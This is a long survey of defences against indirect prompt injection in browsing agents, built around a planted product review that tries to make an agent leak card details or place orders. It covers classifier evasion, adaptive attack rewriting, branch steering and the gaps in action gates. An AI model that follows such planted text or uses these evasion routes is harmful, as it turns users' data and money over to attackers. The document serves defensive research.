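Spotlighting marks outside text instead of removing it. *RAISED* (2026) credits the technique to Hines and colleagues and describes a version in which the developer wraps everything a tool returns in « and » and tells the model not to follow instructions between those marks. This needs no extra model and doesn't discard anything the user wanted the agent to read.

If a review contains the mark that closes the untrusted block, the text after that mark can appear to be outside the block. Encoding the review prevents this. Base64, for example, turns it into letters and digits, so the attacker's punctuation has no effect. Chrome for Developers says this uses about 33% more tokens. But the model still has to decode the review to use it, and then it reads the attacker's instruction.

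*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that no marking can provide security by itself. A useful marking must preserve the differences between texts, or the model could not recover their content. But for any model that follows instructions in the raw text, there is another possible model that follows them in the marked text in the same way. Security therefore depends entirely on the model ignoring instructions in marked text, an assumption the proof cannot check.

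The effect of spotlighting varies by model. *AgentShield* tried it with four models and found no benefit, or a higher ASR, in three. GPT-5-mini resisted every attack with and without spotlighting, so its result is not evidence for or against the method. Spotlighting also does not alert developers to attacks, so those who rely on it may not learn that anyone has attempted one.

### Removing or rewriting suspect passages

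Blocking a whole page because one review contains a malicious instruction also removes the price and the product description. A more selective filter can delete the suspect passage or have a language model rewrite it without the instruction. The simplest form of rewriting paraphrases everything the agent retrieves, in the hope of disrupting attacks that depend on exact wording. *PARSE* describes this as effective on artificial benchmarks, where injections have distinctive phrasing, but indiscriminate, because it also alters legitimate official language.

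Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, rewrite a passage only when it seems to be driving a risky action. Their system waits until the agent proposes something with serious consequences, such as sending a message. It then measures how much each part of the context contributed to the proposal. For a part X, a proposed action Y and the full context C, the influence is

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

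where P is the probability that the model chooses Y. A large value means that the action becomes much less likely once X is removed.

Suppose the agent on the shop page proposes to email an outside address. Removing the user's question about the earbuds would hardly change the probability of that email, but removing the review would make it collapse. The system divides each influence by the length of the proposed action and flags a passage S if

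Δ_S > Δ_U − τ

where U is the user's request and τ sets how cautious the system is. With τ at zero, it flags any passage with more influence than the request. A second model rewrites the flagged passage, keeping its facts and removing its instructions. The system also erases the agent's reasoning from after it read the passage, since that reasoning might lead it back to the same action. The agent then chooses again.

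A smaller model calculates the influences in one batch, so the check adds little delay to harmless tasks. On two agent benchmarks, Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate near zero, with usefulness and speed close to those of an undefended agent. They also prove an upper limit on the chance of a successful attack, but the proof assumes that the rewriting has removed the attack's advantage. This assumption is the part most open to doubt, because the rewriting model has to read the hostile text too. Since the check runs only before risky actions, a planted review can still distort the agent's advice about the earbuds.

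### Filters for document collections

A retrieval system chooses a few documents from a large collection, so a filter can use more information than a single page provides. A provenance check records where each document came from and passes it to the model only if the source is on a trusted list. This blocks a forgery from an unlisted site, however well written it is. But the check also lets through the reviews on a trusted shop's page. A strict list would also prevent a browsing agent from comparing shops that nobody has vetted.

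Similarity and clustering filters compare the retrieved documents with one another. The attack by Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question, all supporting the same false answer. Such texts tend to resemble one another, so a filter can group similar documents and either discard a suspiciously tight group or keep only one document from it. But a single planted text forms no group, and honest news sites often carry nearly identical reports of the same event. The honest document can also be the outlier, as when the attacker wrote four of the five documents retrieved.

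Another group of filters acts on the retriever itself. An attacker can get an irrelevant document retrieved by adding words that make it appear to match the user's question. One common check removes documents with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model. This catches strings of odd words but misses fluent text. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a set of general-knowledge questions, clean documents had an average perplexity of 143, while documents that a language model had rewritten to attract the retriever averaged 74. By this measure, the attacks looked more natural than the real text.

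RAGPart relies on a retriever usually treating a fragment of a document much like the whole. It cuts each document into N fragments, converts each fragment into a list of numbers, and averages the lists in every possible combination of k fragments. It runs a separate search for each combination and selects the documents that appear in the most searches. The attacker's words affect only some of the fragments, and averaging dilutes their effect.

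Five fragments can be combined in threes in ten ways. If the attacker's words are in two fragments, nine of the ten combinations contain at least one poisoned fragment, but only three contain both. If one poisoned fragment is not enough to get a combination retrieved, the attacker wins at most three searches and loses the vote.

RAGMask looks for the attacker's words directly. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides a few words at a time in each one, and recalculates how well the document matches the question. If hiding certain words makes the match much worse, it removes those words and ranks the documents again. RAGMask generally preserved more of the retriever's normal performance than RAGPart did, but it needs more computation for each question.

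In one test on the general-knowledge questions, an undefended retriever returned the rewritten documents for 81% of questions, compared with 7% when RAGPart was used. RAGPart also reduced the share of questions for which the retriever found at least one relevant document, from 94% to 76%. These figures measure which documents reach the model, not whether it then gives a false answer.

### A false statement with no instruction

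The false recall claim about the earbuds could read: "The manufacturer recalled these last month because the battery overheats. The newer model fixes it." The text is visible and fluent and contains no instructions, so an injection classifier that passes it is working correctly.

More training would not solve the problem, because an honest customer could write exactly the same review after a real recall. A classifier that sees only the text must give both reviews the same score. If it blocks the lie, it also blocks a safety warning that the user needs. To tell them apart, the agent would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the manufacturer's list of recalls.

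Benchmarks for injection classifiers largely leave this case out. Chen and colleagues kept a live page only if their models found an instruction meant to redirect the agent. A high score on their test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier protects against false reviews.

The retriever-side methods have the same limit. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. The document is about the capital of France, so it matches the question without any added words for RAGPart to dilute or RAGMask to remove. They conclude that a defence at the retrieval stage cannot stop such a document and that the system has to deal with it when generating the answer.

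### Raising the attacker's cost

Supporters of filters rarely claim that filters stop every attack. Zhang and colleagues present theirs as one component of a larger system, and Chrome for Developers lists classifiers and spotlighting among its "probabilistic guardrails". Supporters argue that a filter need only make attacks more time-consuming. If most planted texts fail, an attacker has to spend longer on each success, and many will not bother.

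Most of the injections already on the web took little effort, which gives this argument some support. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases. They also found archived copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection, so few of the people responsible seem to be keeping up with new defences. A filter that recognises common wording would stop much of this material. However, the search relied on known phrases, so the sample would look repetitive even if more original attacks were widespread.

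Revising an attack can also take little effort. Chen and colleagues built a program that tried an injection on an agent, analysed the failure and rewrote the text, up to 64 times. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent's model, and the revised ones succeeded on 31% to 95%. The program targeted the agents' own resistance, but an attacker could automate tests against a filter in the same way. Underhill (2026) reports in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* that the security firm Lasso got 36% of its attempts past the BrowseSafe classifier within hours, using standard techniques.

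*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) concludes that improving a single detector brings diminishing returns. A detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is usually no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. *PIArena* (2026) ran existing defences on several benchmarks and found that good results on one fixed test may not carry over even to another. *Beyond Pattern Matching* instead recommends combining signals that work in different ways, such as a document's source and its wording, because the attacker must then defeat all of them with the same text.

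How much work a filter adds for an attacker depends largely on whether the attacker can practise against it. Perplexity has published the BrowseSafe model, so anyone can test drafts against it in private until one passes. If a filter is secret, the attacker has to experiment on the live service, where the company may notice. In either case, the attacker does the work once, while a review that gets through can reach the agent of every shopper who opens the page. The extra work may therefore deter someone who wants a single small order, but it matters much less to someone who can plant the same text on a popular site.

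## The case for enforcing rules on the agent's actions

Some planted text will get past any filter, and some of it will fool the model. Rules on the agent's actions are meant to prevent damage even when that happens.

Limiting an agent's actions applies an old principle of computer security, least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its job requires. An agent answering a question about earbuds, for example, does not need access to the user's mailbox. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, argue that training models to resist or detect injections leaves defenders in an arms race with adaptive attackers, and that limits enforced outside the model offer a way out. Zverev and colleagues run their security tests under the pessimistic assumption that once a planted instruction reaches the model that controls the browser, the attacker can choose what the agent does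 next. A rule that holds under that assumption will still hold when attackers write better injections.

### The basic gate

A gate checks every tool call before it runs. The gate Zhao and colleagues built uses the tool's name and arguments, an assessment of what the call would do, any warnings from detectors, and the state of the session. That state includes taint, a mark that records earlier contact with suspect material. Fixed rules then allow the call, block it, or hold it until a person approves it.

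Rules on an agent's actions need to cover the arguments passed to a tool as well as the tool itself. An agent that can run commands on a computer uses the same tool to list the files in a folder and to send a password file to a stranger, so a rule based only on the tool's name would have to permit both or neither. In the earbuds case, a gate could allow visits to product pages, send any order for review and block outgoing mail.

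Zhao and colleagues also ran their gate on 123 ordinary tasks to see how often it would interrupt them. Of 899 tool calls, it sent eight for review and blocked one. They caution that their custom rules did not cover many of the tools these tasks used, so an agent with more sensitive accounts might be interrupted more often. They had written seven rules specifically for the wallet, mailbox and other resources in their attack tests, which made those attacks easier to stop than they would be in an unfamiliar setting.

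### Why browser actions are hard to judge

A gate works best when each tool has one clear effect. A call to `send_email` contains the recipient and the message, so a rule can check both. A browsing agent's tools are less specific. Clicking element e12 may follow a link, place an order or delete an account. Zverev and colleagues point out that the software around the model cannot predict which, because the page's scripts and the site's servers determine what happens. Allowing every click would let a hijacked agent do anything the user could do, while sending every click for review would leave the user with about as much work as doing the task alone.

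Blocking particular actions doesn't help much either, because an agent can usually reach the same page in several ways. Meng and colleagues tried to keep an agent away from the site Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to it. The agent could still search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

Three recent designs do not need to predict what a click will do. SOPGuard checks the source of the text the agent is typing, ceLLMate checks the web request a click produces, and SPIDES checks what the agent had read before it acted.

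### SOPGuard: asking before data crosses origins

Wang and colleagues designed SOPGuard to apply the same-origin policy to the agent itself. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores what the agent read together with the page's origin. The agent often turns this material into something new, such as a summary or an average, so SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which stored items went into the result. SOPGuard then assigns the origins of all those items to the result.

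The check comes when the agent is about to type text into a page. SOPGuard looks up the set of origins attached to the text, O_x, and compares it with the origin of the page, o(w). It pauses the agent if

there is some o in O_x with o ≠ o(w).

A pop-up then shows the two origins, and the user can approve or deny the transfer. Wang and colleagues chose to ask rather than block because users often want to move data between sites, for example to send order details to a friend. In their view, approval turns an automatic transfer into a manual one, which the same-origin policy has always permitted.

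A simpler design would label everything the agent wrote with every origin it had visited. That would never miss a source, but after one visit to a bank the user would get a warning about every form on every other site. SOPGuard avoids most of these false alarms by using a language model to trace the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a hostile page can try to mislead the model about where the text came from. If the model attributes the card details to the page the agent is typing into, no warning appears.

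In the earbuds case, a hijacked agent that opens the user's webmail and types in the card details would trigger the pop-up, because the details came from the shop. But if the review leads the agent to press "Buy now", the agent types nothing, so SOPGuard does not intervene. It also would not stop the agent from posting the card details in the shop's own public reviews.

### ceLLMate: blocking requests the task does not need

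A click that changes something on a site's servers has to send them a web request, and the request reveals much more about the action than the click does. For example, when someone adds an access key to a GitLab account, the browser sends a request to an address ending in `user_settings/ssh_keys`. ceLLMate therefore allows or blocks requests as they leave the browser, regardless of how the agent reached the button.

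The gate still needs a way to interpret each request. Meng and colleagues want each site's developers to publish an agent sitemap, a list that matches requests to named actions. In their Amazon example, different address patterns correspond to `ViewCart`, `UpdateCart` and `PlaceOrder`. The developers also write policies that allow an action, deny it or set a condition on it, such as a maximum order total. A company's administrators or another trusted third party can do this work if the site's developers do not.

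When the user sets a task, a language model identifies the sites involved, picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish the task, and fills in any limits. The model receives only the user's task and the policy descriptions, so no web page can influence its choice. The user confirms the resulting policies, which then stay fixed until the user changes them. A browser extension then checks every request against these policies and blocks requests to unrelated sites.

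Suppose the user asks whether the earbuds on shop.com are worth buying. The policy would let the agent read product pages on shop.com and nothing more. If the review hijacks the agent, the policy blocks the request to open the mailbox, which is on another site, and any attempt to place an order. If the user had asked the agent to buy the earbuds for no more than £80, the policy would have to permit an order up to that amount.

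Even a spending limit is hard to enforce. A hijacked agent could get around a $50 limit by placing two orders for $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders. On Amazon, the total appears on the checkout page but not in the request that places the order, so ceLLMate's extension has to read it from the page beforehand and make sure it is still correct when the order goes out.

Meng and colleagues tested how well three models chose policies for 209 tasks in retail, travel and software development. Each model picked exactly the right set for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. The models did less well on 32 retail tasks that also needed a limit, getting between 26 and 31 completely right. Some mistakes left out a permission, which would stop the agent from finishing, and others added one, which would let a hijacked agent do more. The user is supposed to catch both kinds of mistake when confirming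 the policies.

To test the gate itself, the team assumed that an attacker had already taken full control. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attackers' goals from WASP's GitLab tests, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, while ceLLMate enforced the policy for an innocent task about a GitLab issue. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every goal required an action that the policy excluded, so the result confirms that the gate blocks excluded actions but doesn't show how many attacks would use only actions that a policy allows.

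Meng and colleagues note that Chrome grants its agent either read-only or read-write access to an origin. ceLLMate gives finer control, but it depends on someone writing and updating a map for each site. The user also has to name the site. For example, ceLLMate rejects the request "purchase a coffee maker" as too vague and grants no permissions, so it is poorly suited to a user who wants the agent to find the best price among unfamiliar shops.

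### SPIDES: checking what influenced the action

If the user has asked for a purchase, ceLLMate will allow an order whether the agent chose the product on the user's instructions or on a hostile reviewer's. SPIDES tries to tell these cases apart using the labels on the page and the label it keeps for the agent's context, (I_ctx, R_ctx).

Zverev and colleagues use these labels to define two conditions. The first, trusted action, holds when nothing untrusted could have influenced the call. If v stands for any hidden variable in the call's arguments and I_v for its integrity mark, then

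P_T holds when I_ctx = trusted and I_v = trusted for every v.

The other condition, permitted flow, concerns the recipient. Let o be the origin that the action targets, and let R_arg be the set of readers permitted for every variable in the arguments. Then

P_F holds when o ∈ R_arg ∩ R_ctx.

This has to include the context's own reader list, because when the agent writes text itself, it can repeat private details it has read. If a call contains no variables, only the context's list matters.

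The action and its target determine which condition applies. The "trusted" origins in the table are those on the list the user maintains.

| Action | Condition for running without the user's approval |
|---|---|
| Reading a page or switching tabs | None |
| Clicking, navigating, pressing keys or submitting a form on a trusted origin | P_T |
| The same actions on an untrusted origin | P_T or P_F |
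| Filling in a field or choosing an option without submitting, on any origin | P_T or P_F |
| Running code in the page | SPIDES always blocks this |

The rule is stricter for trusted origins because SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on those sites, so a click there could spend money or delete something. On other sites, the main danger is that the agent will give data away. Checking whether the user is logged in would be more precise, but Zverev and colleagues consider this hard to track because a login on one site can carry over to others.

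On the shop page, the review and the card details start out hidden. The agent can have the quarantined model assess the review and pass the answer directly to the user, so the agent's context stays trusted.

Suppose the agent inspects the review, which makes the context untrusted, and the hostile text takes control of the agent. The agent then tries to open the user's webmail. The webmail site is a trusted origin because the user has an account there, so navigating to it requires P_T. That condition fails, so SPIDES asks the user before continuing.

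The agent might instead try to enter the card details in a form on the attacker's site. Here either condition would be enough. P_T still fails because the context is untrusted. The card's permitted readers are the user and shop.com, so

R_arg ∩ R_ctx = {user, shop.com},

which does not include the attacker's site. P_F fails as well, and SPIDES again asks the user. If the agent tries to put the card details in a public review on shop.com, it can type them in, because shop.com is a permitted reader. Submitting the review requires P_T, so SPIDES stops the agent at that point.

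If the user asked for the earbuds and the agent never read the review, the agent can inspect the card details and press the order button without interruption while the context is still trusted. But once it has read a single review, it needs approval for every click on a trusted site, even on a link to the returns policy, because SPIDES cannot distinguish harmless clicks from harmful ones.

The "or" in these rules also means that SPIDES lets private data go to a site that is not on the data's reader list, provided no untrusted content has influenced the agent. Zverev and colleagues allow this because an attacker could not have caused the transfer. However, an agent can leak data by mistake, as in Wang and colleagues' example of a page summary that includes a frame's private contents. If the frame's contents are labelled as trusted, reading them leaves the context trusted, so P_T holds and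 SPIDES lets the agent type the summary into the other site's page.

### Planning before reading

Hostile text can redirect an agent because the model reads it while deciding what to do next. Another approach is to make those decisions in advance. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has one model write a complete program from the user's request before it sees any outside content. An interpreter then runs the program and calls a quarantined model when something needs reading. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the programs use a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against rules about those sources.

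For the earbuds question, the program might fetch the product details and the reviews, have the quarantined model rate each review, and return the average rating. None of these steps sends an email, and a review cannot add a step that does.

The original CaMeL paper tested the system with tools that have clear, predictable effects. When an agent works through a screen, the planner has to write instructions for pages it has never seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) handles this by having the planner prepare for many possible situations. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second check compares the description with a prediction in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with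 about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's original kind of task. Around half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

Fixing the whole plan in advance made the agent considerably less flexible. Foerster and colleagues took 109 desktop tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in the ordinary way. With a fixed plan, it completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 at least once in five attempts, but the repeated attempts would help a user only if something could identify the successful one. Vague requests such as "Increase font here" were especially difficult because the planner could not determine what "here" referred to.

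An attacker can also make the agent take the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most of their plans included a step for dismissing cookie notices. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to a site the attacker controlled. The team tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking another model to check, but neither reliably prevented such attacks. ceLLMate would address part of this weakness, because its gate on web requests could stop the agent from reaching an unrelated site.

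Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that agents should stop using the screen where they can. If a site offered functions such as "search products" and "add to basket", with known inputs and effects, a model could write a program that used them without seeing the page. Six annotators reviewed 860 tasks from the WebArena benchmark and judged that such a program was possible for every one. For 81% of the tasks, the program would not need a language model while it ran. The rest would need a quarantined model for jobs such as judging the tone of a review.

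These judgements assume that every site provides a complete and trustworthy set of functions, but few do. The existing interface of WebArena's forum supports only a third of its tasks. The benchmark also contains no requests like "read my emails and complete all the action items", where the agent cannot know what to do until it has read text from other people. Piet and colleagues accept that their approach does not suit such requests, which people may well want a browsing agent to handle.

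Some of the same researchers then built a working agent called Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote the missing functions for four WebArena sites by hand and compared Baya with agents that choose one action at a time. The attack figures come from WASP's tests on two of those sites.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time |
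|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Step by step, with the browser and the same functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Step by step, with the browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

The middle row shows that better tools alone do not make an agent secure, since an agent that reads hostile text before choosing a function can still choose the wrong one. Baya's completion rate suggests that planning ahead need not make an agent less capable on a site prepared for it. However, Baya is less flexible because it can only do things for which it has a function, and a shop that nobody has prepared has no functions.

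When its program fails, Baya can rewrite it up to three times, using error messages such as a note that a quantity is missing. These messages must never include text from the site's users, or an attacker could use them to reach the planner. Automating the preparation of new sites carries a similar risk. Piet and colleagues warn that a model exploring a live site to write functions for it could pick up a planted instruction and build it into a function that later tasks treat as trusted.

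### Enforcement in the operating system

An agent that can run commands on the user's computer may do damage without sending any web request. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, a system that moves the checks on an agent's actions into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Argus compares these calls with the task the user set. If a call does not fit the task, Argus stops the process responsible and tells the agent what happened, so that the agent can try another way to finish the task.

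Argus works with existing agents without changes to their code, and a hijacked agent has little chance of switching it off. In tests with four models, its success rate against attacks ranged from 61% to 100%, and the agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness. But Kashyap and colleagues built it for agents that run commands, and it would reveal less about what an agent does in a browser. The kernel can detect that the browser is exchanging encrypted data with a shop, but not whether the agent is reading a review or placing an order. Argus could still help if a hijacked browsing agent downloaded a program and tried to run it.

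### What rules on actions miss

An attacker can do harm using only actions that the task requires. Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate cannot prevent this, because if the policy lets the agent comment on GitLab issues, the gate does not check the comments' content. They left WASP's Reddit attacks out of their test partly because most of those attacks aim to make the agent post harmful comments, and posting is a legitimate action. A policy that allows one order under £80 likewise permits an order for the wrong earbuds.

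Fixing the plan in advance leaves the same gap. Piet and colleagues give the example of an agent that must approve a proposed code change if the change is sound. A planted comment can cause the quarantined model to report that bad code is sound, and the program, running as written, then approves it. SPIDES is stricter because it would prompt the user for approval before an action that depended on untrusted text, but the user would then have to judge the code.

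False answers can bypass the gate, because an agent that repeats the review's invented recall to the user takes no action that a rule could check. Piet and colleagues regard ordinary misinformation as a separate problem from agent security, since a false review could mislead a human reader too. That limit is reasonable for a system meant to prevent hijacking, but a user who trusts the agent's summary may still buy the attacker's product themselves, and no rule on the agent's actions applies to that purchase.

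Many of these designs also hand the difficult cases to the user. Suppose an attacker has taken over the agent. Let a be the chance that the gate allows the harmful action, r the chance that it sends the action for review, and h the chance that the user approves it on review. The chance of harm is then

a + r × h.

If the user approves everything, asking for approval offers no more protection than allowing the action outright. Zverev and colleagues assume an ideal user who can always distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, so h is zero. Real users have less information. Someone who asked the agent to email the price of the earbuds to a friend would expect SOPGuard to warn that data is moving from the shop to the mailbox. The warning would show the same two origins if the product review had changed the recipient or added the card details.

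ceLLMate asks for approval before the agent has read anything, so an attacker cannot influence the timing or the content of the question. In return, the user has to decide at the start which permissions the whole task will need. A user who is unsure may accept a broader policy than necessary to avoid having the task fail halfway, and a hijacked agent can then use the extra permissions without any further question.

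## The case for stacking imperfect layers

Page labels, filters and rules on actions each leave gaps. Browser makers argue that these gaps matter less when the layers are combined, because each layer uses different evidence and an attack has to get past them all. On the shop page, a classifier checks the wording of the hostile review, and a gate checks the email the agent proposes to send. A reviewer who finds wording that the classifier misses still has to get the email past the gate.

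In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, argues for layered defences in Google's browser. Parker accepts that the model planning the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" to injection because it reads web pages. The layers around it are meant to make harm "difficult and costly" for attackers. They add less protection the more often they fail on the same attacks.

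### How miss rates combine

Suppose three layers check each attack in turn, and let M₁, M₂ and M₃ stand for a miss by the first, second and third. The chance that an attack passes all three is

P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

where the upright bar means "given". The second factor is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that the first layer has already missed. Those may be unusually subtle attacks, so this rate can be much higher than the second layer's miss rate on attacks in general.

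If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks and the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, which is no better than a single layer. Between these extremes, the second layer might miss half of what passes the first, and the third might miss 80% of what remains, so 4% get through. In all three cases, each layer could show the same 10% miss rate when tested separately, so a developer cannot tell from separate tests which case applies.

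A weaker layer can be the better addition if it catches more of the attacks that the existing layer misses. For example, a classifier might miss 10% of attacks. A second classifier, trained on similar examples, might also miss 10% overall but 80% of those the first missed, so together they would miss 8% of attacks. A rule limiting the agent's actions might miss 40% of all attacks, and the same 40% of those the classifier missed, because the wording of an attack doesn't affect the rule. The classifier and the rule together would miss 4%.

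These rates describe a fixed collection of attacks, and an adaptive attacker may get past every layer far more often.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Another layer that cut the chance per attempt to 0.1% would reduce this to about 10%, and the attacker would need 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%. Stacking layers therefore makes the attacker try more often, which takes time and increases the risk of detection, but a patient attacker may still succeed.

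In practice, attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The most likely explanation is that attacks succeed easily in some situations but fail in others, whatever variation the attacker tries.

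Safeguards can also lose much of their value against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, a setting close to browsing. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%.

Each time a shopper's agent visits a page with a planted review, the attack gets another attempt. If one visit in 1,000 ends in harm, 100,000 visits will harm about 100 people. A classifier usually gives the same text the same score on every visit, so a review that passes once will keep passing until somebody updates the classifier or removes the review. Until then, protection depends on the other layers.

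### Chrome's five layers

Google published Chrome's design in December 2025, before it released the browser's agent features. An attack on the earbuds page would meet the layers in this order.

The first layer is origin sets. For each task, Chrome's design keeps one list of origins the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. A gating function that is not exposed to untrusted web content selects the origins relevant to the task. Chrome does not show the model any frame from an unlisted origin, so a hostile instruction in an unrelated advertisement never reaches the agent. The hostile review still reaches it because the review shares an origin with the shop, which is relevant to the task.

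The origin sets also apply when the agent tries to open a new site. If the review contains an instruction to open the user's webmail, a model checks whether that site is relevant to the task before Chrome loads it. Webmail is not relevant to a question about earbuds. A hijacked agent could also try to leak the card details by writing them into a web address and visiting it, so Chrome allows the model to generate only addresses that are already known and public.

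The next layer, spotlighting, directs Gemini to follow the user's instructions over anything on the page. Google has also trained the model on known attacks. If the review still influences Gemini, a classifier may catch it. The classifier checks every page for injections while Gemini plans its next step, and Chrome blocks actions based on content the classifier judges to be an attack. Chrome's existing scam detection also runs.

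The fourth layer is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. It receives a description of each proposed action, with no unfiltered web content, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If the review has led the agent to press "Buy now" when the user only asked whether the earbuds were any good, the critic can veto the purchase. The planning model then has to try something else, and it can hand control back to the user if the critic keeps vetoing its proposals.

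Parker says this separation prevents a web page from poisoning the critic directly. The page may still influence the critic indirectly if the description of an action includes words that a hijacked planner chose. The critic also has less context than the planner, so it may be worse at judging whether an unusual step is part of a legitimate task.

Finally, Chrome requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a password stored in Google Password Manager. The model never has direct access to the stored passwords. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or have the user complete the step. The user can also follow a log of the agent's work and stop the agent at any time.

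The restriction on web addresses and the list of sensitive sites are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code applies a fixed rule and gives the same result every time. The origin sets are only partly deterministic, because code can withhold a page from the model or refuse a click, but a model helps to decide which origins belong in the sets. Spotlighting, the classifier and the critic all depend on a model's judgement. The pause before a purchase probably does too, since the agent has to recognise that an action is consequential.

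Origin sets are the only layer that Parker describes as incomplete at launch. The first version tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act, so Chrome had no separate list of sites that the agent could only read. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected people's tasks.

A month or two after the post, Gemini in Chrome still had the cross-site access that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe. Chrome has since begun its WebMCP trial. The hints could give several of these layers better information, but only on sites that supply them.

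Google tests the whole stack with automated attacks. Security researchers write the first examples, and language models produce variations on them. Google prioritises content that could reach many people, such as social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting damage, such as those that make payments or steal credentials. Engineers use the resulting attack success rates to judge each change to the browser. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. But the launch post gives no attack success rates for the stack or any single layer, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often the layers fail together.

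### Anthropic's results with and without safeguards

Anthropic has published such rates for its own browser agents. In November 2025, it tested Claude for Chrome against an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The safeguards included classifiers that scanned untrusted content and a response that steered the model when they detected an attack. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, out of those the model encountered.

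| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

With the original safeguards, about 95% of the attacks that would have fooled Opus 4.5 still succeeded, and the small improvement could be due to chance. With the improved safeguards, that share fell to about 18%. These percentages approximate the conditional miss rate in the formula above because they cover only attacks that the model itself does not resist.

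Anthropic described even a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. If attempts were independent, a rate of 1.4% would give an attacker about a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true chance was probably lower, since successes tend to cluster in the same situations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, contains a newer browser test. In its strongest safeguards, called auto mode, probes inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both, because they separately check the model's inputs and its actions.

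The test used 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The attempt rates are the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the scenario counts are the number of scenarios in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% | 0 |
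| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% | 1 |

For Fable 5.1 without safeguards, the chance of a breach rose from 2.64% on one attempt to about 9% within ten attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have risen to about 23%.

The results with auto mode are good evidence that the safeguards stop attacks of this kind, but they do not establish that the true rate is zero. With no breaches in 110 scenarios, the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could breach might still be as high as 2.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Red teamers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to get past auto mode. The 2025 test used an adaptive attacker, so the fall from 1.4% to zero reflects both better defences and a different kind of test. Anthropic switched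 on both parts of auto mode together, so the browser results do not show whether the probes or the tool-call classifier contributed more.

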